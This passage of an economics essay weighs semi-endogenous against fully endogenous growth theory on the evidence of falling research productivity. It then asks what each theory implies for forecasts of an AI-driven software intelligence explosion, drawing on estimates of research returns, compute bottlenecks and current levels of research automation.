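Other recent work also fails to settle how strong dilution is. Franceschini (2025), in *The Innovation Long-Run Risk Component*, combined research, knowledge spillovers and product proliferation in a single variable, "effective R&D", and found that shocks to research have persistent effects on the economy. Persistence alone doesn't distinguish the two theories, because a semi-endogenous economy also adjusts slowly.

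### What happened after 2000

Kruse-Andersen and Herzer had more recent data than Ha and Howitt. The semi-endogenous model did worse in Ha and Howitt's forecast comparison because it predicted a slowdown that had not come by 2000. TFP growth did slow later, falling from well over 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2007 to about half a percent between 2007 and 2019 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for private business. The pandemic makes the years just after 2019 hard to interpret.

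Research spending rose from about 2.6 percent of GDP in 2000 to about 3.4 percent in the early 2020s, according to the National Science Foundation. That is well above the peak of 2.9 percent in Ha and Howitt's data. With λ = 1, as Ha and Howitt estimated, their fully endogenous model implies that this increase should have raised TFP growth from about 1.5 to 2 percent a year, but TFP growth fell.

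The semi-endogenous model does better. With Ha and Howitt's own r of 0.26, research effort that grows by 2 to 3 percent a year, roughly as fast as the number of US researchers has grown since 2000, supports TFP growth of 0.5 to 0.8 percent a year.

This slowdown is a single episode with other possible causes, including the financial crisis and the end of the 1990s computer boom. The semi-endogenous forecasts were also wrong for one or two decades before they looked right. And if US firms draw on research from around the world, the rapid growth of research in China should have softened the slowdown. Even so, the ratio that had been the best evidence for fully endogenous growth has risen since 2000 without the growth that theory predicts.

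### Does dilution explain falling research productivity?

Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, has clearly fallen for the economy as a whole, and both theories can explain that. In fully endogenous theory, it falls because research is spread over more product lines, so productivity within each line should stay constant. In semi-endogenous theory, research should also get harder within each line.

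In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues measured research productivity within single lines of research. In the best-known case, computer chips, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but this came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by nearly 7 percent a year. They also found that research productivity declined in medical research and in work on crop yields.

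Dilution between lines cannot explain a fall in research productivity within one line. If chips are counted as many lines, dilution could explain the fall only if those lines had multiplied by nearly 7 percent a year. That is several times faster than the workforce grew, whereas the theory ties the number of lines to the workforce in the long run. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year since the 1930s. If lines multiply as fast as workers, at a little over 1 percent a year, dilution accounts for only about a quarter of that.

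Research gets harder at very different rates in different fields. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year while the research needed grew by about 7 percent, so with λ = 1, φ for chips is about 0.8. That is far above the value of about −2 that Jones found for the whole economy.

Another objection is that researchers can move from less productive lines of research to new ones. Bloom and colleagues responded with data on firms, which can change their products, and found that research productivity fell in most firms too.

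Klüppel and Knott, in *Are ideas being fished out?*, concluded instead from data on US firms that fishing out cannot explain the decline. They estimated that firms produce more new knowledge when the existing stock is larger, and that the highest research productivity among firms has been rising.

Their result conflicts with Kruse-Andersen's, but it is a weaker challenge to semi-endogenous theory than it first appears. They define fishing out as φ below 0, whereas research productivity falls whenever φ is below 1. They also found that research productivity kept declining from year to year after they controlled for each firm's knowledge and research staff, as it would if firms were using up a common pool of ideas.

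Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, questioned the link between ideas and growth instead. They matched patents to US firms over more than four decades and found that patents per researcher had risen, while the relation between patents and firm growth had stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting had declined. If they are right, estimates of φ based on TFP are too low, because they reflect a slowdown that began outside research. But their argument holds only if a patent represents about as much new knowledge now as it did in the 1980s. Since then the yearly number of US patents has more than quadrupled without any lasting rise in growth, so the average patent may contain less new knowledge than before.

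## What does the answer change in forecasts of AI-driven research?

AI can raise research effort in two ways. It can multiply the effort of human researchers once, as a better instrument would, or it can do the research itself, so that each improvement in AI adds to the effort behind the next one. The two theories make different predictions in both cases, and in the second, which theory is right can determine whether progress speeds up or dies down.

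### One tenfold increase in effort

Suppose that AI makes research effort ten times what it would otherwise have been. In a semi-endogenous economy, productivity (A) ends up 10^r times as high as on its old path, and its growth returns to the old rate. With Herzer's r for the United States, about 0.375, productivity ends up 2.4 times as high. In a fully endogenous economy, growth is 10^λ times as fast for as long as the extra effort lasts, provided that the effort doesn't also create new product lines. With Herzer's λ of 0.13, growth would be 1.35 times as fast.

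Because that λ came from a faulty conversion, the table also gives results for λ = 1. The numbers follow from the idea production function, with growth of 1 percent before the jump and r = 0.375 in the semi-endogenous rows.

| Model | Growth at first | Growth after 40 years | A relative to its old path after 10 years | After 40 years | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous, λ = 0.13 | 1.35% | 1.29% | 1.035 | 1.14 | 2.4 |
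| Fully endogenous, λ = 0.13 | 1.35% | 1.35% | 1.036 | 1.15 | no limit |
| Semi-endogenous, λ = 1 | 10% | 1.45% | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Fully endogenous, λ = 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.5 | 37 | no limit |

The two theories make almost the same predictions for forty years if λ = 0.13, but they diverge within a decade if λ = 1. At the lower value, the fully endogenous economy takes about 250 years to become 2.4 times as productive as on its old path. So a forecaster who expects most additional research to be duplicated can largely ignore the dispute when forecasting 2060.

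Research also needs laboratories and equipment, so ten times as many researchers produce less than ten times the effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets research effort equal to cognitive labour to the power 0.7 times physical inputs to the power 0.3, because wages make up about 70 percent of US research spending. With physical inputs unchanged, a tenfold increase in cognitive labour raises effort only fivefold, and the eventual gain in the semi-endogenous model falls from 2.4 times to 1.8 times.

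### When software does the research

Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work a fixed stock of computers can do. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so X = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the idea production function, with the number of product lines fixed, gives

g = cA^(λ+φ−1)

where c collects the constants. Growth rises with A if λ is greater than 1−φ, which is the same as r > 1. If r is below 1, growth slows as A rises, because research gets harder faster than the AI workforce expands.

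If λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7, r is 1.67 and each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) take just under six years, and growth is by then four times as fast as at the start. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite in under eight years, so it must fail before then. If φ is 0.3 instead, r is 0.71 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take twenty years, and growth falls to a quarter of its initial rate.

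With φ = 1, the result depends on whether research effort is diluted across a growing number of research lines. If the number of lines is fixed, growth is proportional to A^λ and accelerates for any positive λ. If the number of lines grows in proportion to research effort, effort per line and growth both stay constant, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

Fully endogenous theory ties the number of lines to the human workforce and doesn't specify how AI researchers would affect it. Within one AI company over a year or two, a fixed number of lines seems more plausible, since managers can put all the new researchers on the next model. In that case, the theory implies explosive growth for AI, even though it implies steady growth for the economy. All of this is derived from the equations, without evidence about AI.

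### What forecasters assume

Most AI forecasters start from the semi-endogenous model. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh the feedback from AI researchers against diminishing returns to software research in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* Davidson and Houlden derive their simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* from the semi-endogenous model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) relies on estimates from the same model and concludes that accelerating growth is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive.

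Three papers from autumn 2026 continue this line of work: *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). All three cite Bloom and colleagues on falling research productivity, but none cites Ha and Howitt, Madsen or Herzer, so their choice of model does not rest on the cointegration tests. A better justification is that with the semi-endogenous equation, whether r exceeds 1 can be estimated from data, whereas assuming φ = 1 and a fixed number of lines would guarantee acceleration from the start.

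Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can do all of the research. The model builds on work by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in which production consists of many tasks and the ones that machines cannot do limit total output. For an explosion to occur in this model, the cost of running AI on the tasks it can already do and the share of tasks it can't do must both fall fast enough.

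In Tadepalli's semi-endogenous model, making AI able to do more tasks is not enough on its own, because it spreads a fixed stock of computers over more tasks without adding to the total supply of AI labour. With φ = 1 and no further dilution, that fixed supply could sustain steady growth but not acceleration.

### How large is r for software?

The simplest estimates of r divide the growth of A by the growth of research effort, as Jones did for the US economy. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls to a third each year and that research inputs triple each year, so r is about 1. Tadepalli instead measures efficiency by the computing power needed to run a model at a given level, supplemented by training data. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07.

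Tadepalli collected earlier estimates of the returns to software R&D in several fields. Epoch AI's researchers introduced new methods for estimating these returns in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and applied them to fields including computer chess. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill added estimates for language models and computer vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

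| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges excludes 1. In Tadepalli's simulations, both conditions for an explosion hold in 49 percent of draws, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress matters more to the result than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

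The data are weak for both software progress and research effort, the two quantities used to calculate r. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress that run from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for everything that goes into a frontier model. If research effort triples each year, these estimates imply values of r from 0.4 to 2.1. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by the number of people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields.

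These estimates also presuppose semi-endogenous theory, so they can't be evidence for it. They treat the ratio of the two growth rates as λ/(1−φ), which is correct only if φ is below 1. If φ = 1 and dilution is complete, the ratio can't be interpreted this way.

The same data do provide some evidence on the dispute, though. Laboratory staff has more than doubled each year since late 2022, while Cunningham and colleagues describe software progress as smooth and steady. Jones found the same pattern in the US economy. With φ = 1, a fixed number of lines and λ = 0.5, staff growth of 2.4-fold a year should have made software progress about 3.7 times faster within three years. Progress on one measure of capability did speed up. According to the evaluator METR, the length of task that AI can complete doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, but every 131 days since 2023. That is only a 1.5-fold speed-up,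 and growing computing power contributed to it. So the most explosive version of the theory fits recent history poorly, unless λ is small or research lines have multiplied along with staff.

Even a well-measured r would not determine how fast an explosion would be. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over three fields and got λ = 1.40 and φ = −0.01, so r is about 1.4. Under full automation, each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling every 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

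But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort more than doubles the flow of ideas, the opposite of what happens when researchers duplicate each other's work. Tadepalli's model, like most others, rules out a λ above 1. With the same r and λ = 0.5, the tenfold speed-up takes 44 months instead of 17 and requires software to improve about 15 million-fold instead of 370-fold. It is unclear whether software can improve that much. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, and Davidson and Houlden treat the distance to those limits as a separate uncertainty.

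### Can national estimates stand in for software?

Herzer's r of 0.37 for the United States is far below 1. If it held for software and λ were 1, each doubling would take about three times as long as the last, and the feedback would soon fade.

However, A has different units in the two cases. Doubling the efficiency of running a model doubles the number of AI researchers, but a country's number of researchers does not double when its TFP does. If research effort rises by η percent for each 1 percent rise in A, the condition for acceleration is ηr > 1. An estimate of r is therefore of little use for predicting acceleration without the η for the same measure of A. The value of r also varies greatly between fields. Bloom and colleagues' figures for computer chips imply an r of about 5.

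The problem of units affects the software estimates too. Most are based on gains in training efficiency, which yield better models rather than more copies, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a better model is worth. Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on its first GPT models. Chan and colleagues use the same point to argue that r could understate the feedback. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, gains in capability could add more to research effort than the usual calculation allows.

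### Experiments need computing power

AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and a sudden increase in AI researchers doesn't supply more computing power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research effort as depending on labour to the power γ and experimental computing power to the power 1−γ. If computing power is fixed and only labour rises with A, the condition becomes γr > 1. With γ = 0.7, r must exceed about 1.4. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If γ equals that share, r must exceed about 3, which is above every central estimate in the table.

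That calculation assumes that labour can partly replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether it can. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of computing power need not stop an intelligence explosion. They become strong complements in an alternative model that allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, and adding researchers then achieves little without more computing power. The data do not show which model is right.

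If the second is right, the stock of computers caps research effort, and the forecast again depends on whether constant effort can sustain growth.

Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments, and that better software may reduce the compute each experiment needs. If that compute falls in proportion to A, the condition returns to r > 1. But the reply fails if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, because better software then reduces the compute needed for both the experiments and those models, and the bottleneck remains.

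Past progress may also have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many software improvements help large models much more than small ones. Estimates of r from a period when computing power was growing quickly would then be too high for a period when it is fixed. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more computing power. If computing power were fixed, they could look for other methods.

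### A jump outside the data

The number of researchers in the G-5 countries took more than forty years to grow eightfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least two million researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. No sample in the growth literature contains a jump of that size, and λ could be much lower for such a jump than for gradual growth. Some problems must also be solved in sequence, and a large training run can take three months.

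There is already some evidence of rapidly diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while spending on human labour continued to produce further gains. This may change as agents improve.

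The laboratory data at least cover faster growth than the national data, since staff more than doubled each year. An initial jump in research effort can cause a boom even if r is below 1. Suppose that software efficiency was doubling every year and that automation multiplies research effort by a hundred. With λ = 0.5, progress becomes ten times as fast. With φ = 0.3, it then slows, returning to its old pace after about six years. By then software is 100,000 times as efficient as at the start, rather than the 64 times it would have reached without automation. Limits on software or computing power could end the boom earlier.

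### How strong is the feedback now?

AI does not yet do most AI research by itself. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. This is not AI's share of all research, because it covers only tasks of that length that people chose to delegate. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for running models.

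A figure from Anthropic comes closer to such a share. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Under the baseline assumption in Tadepalli's model about how well one task can replace another, automating 26 percent of the work can raise research effort at most 2.2-fold, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. The limit is 1.35-fold if tasks cannot replace each other at all, and almost sixfold if they replace each other as easily as Tadepalli's range allows. For now, AI's contribution looks more like a one-off increase in research effort than a closed loop.

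Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If r = 1, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point gained on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, or about 9 percent more productive per point over the 16 points gained since February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

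Their conclusion depends on r. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's value for language models, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 8 percent, and the engineers' figure would already exceed it.
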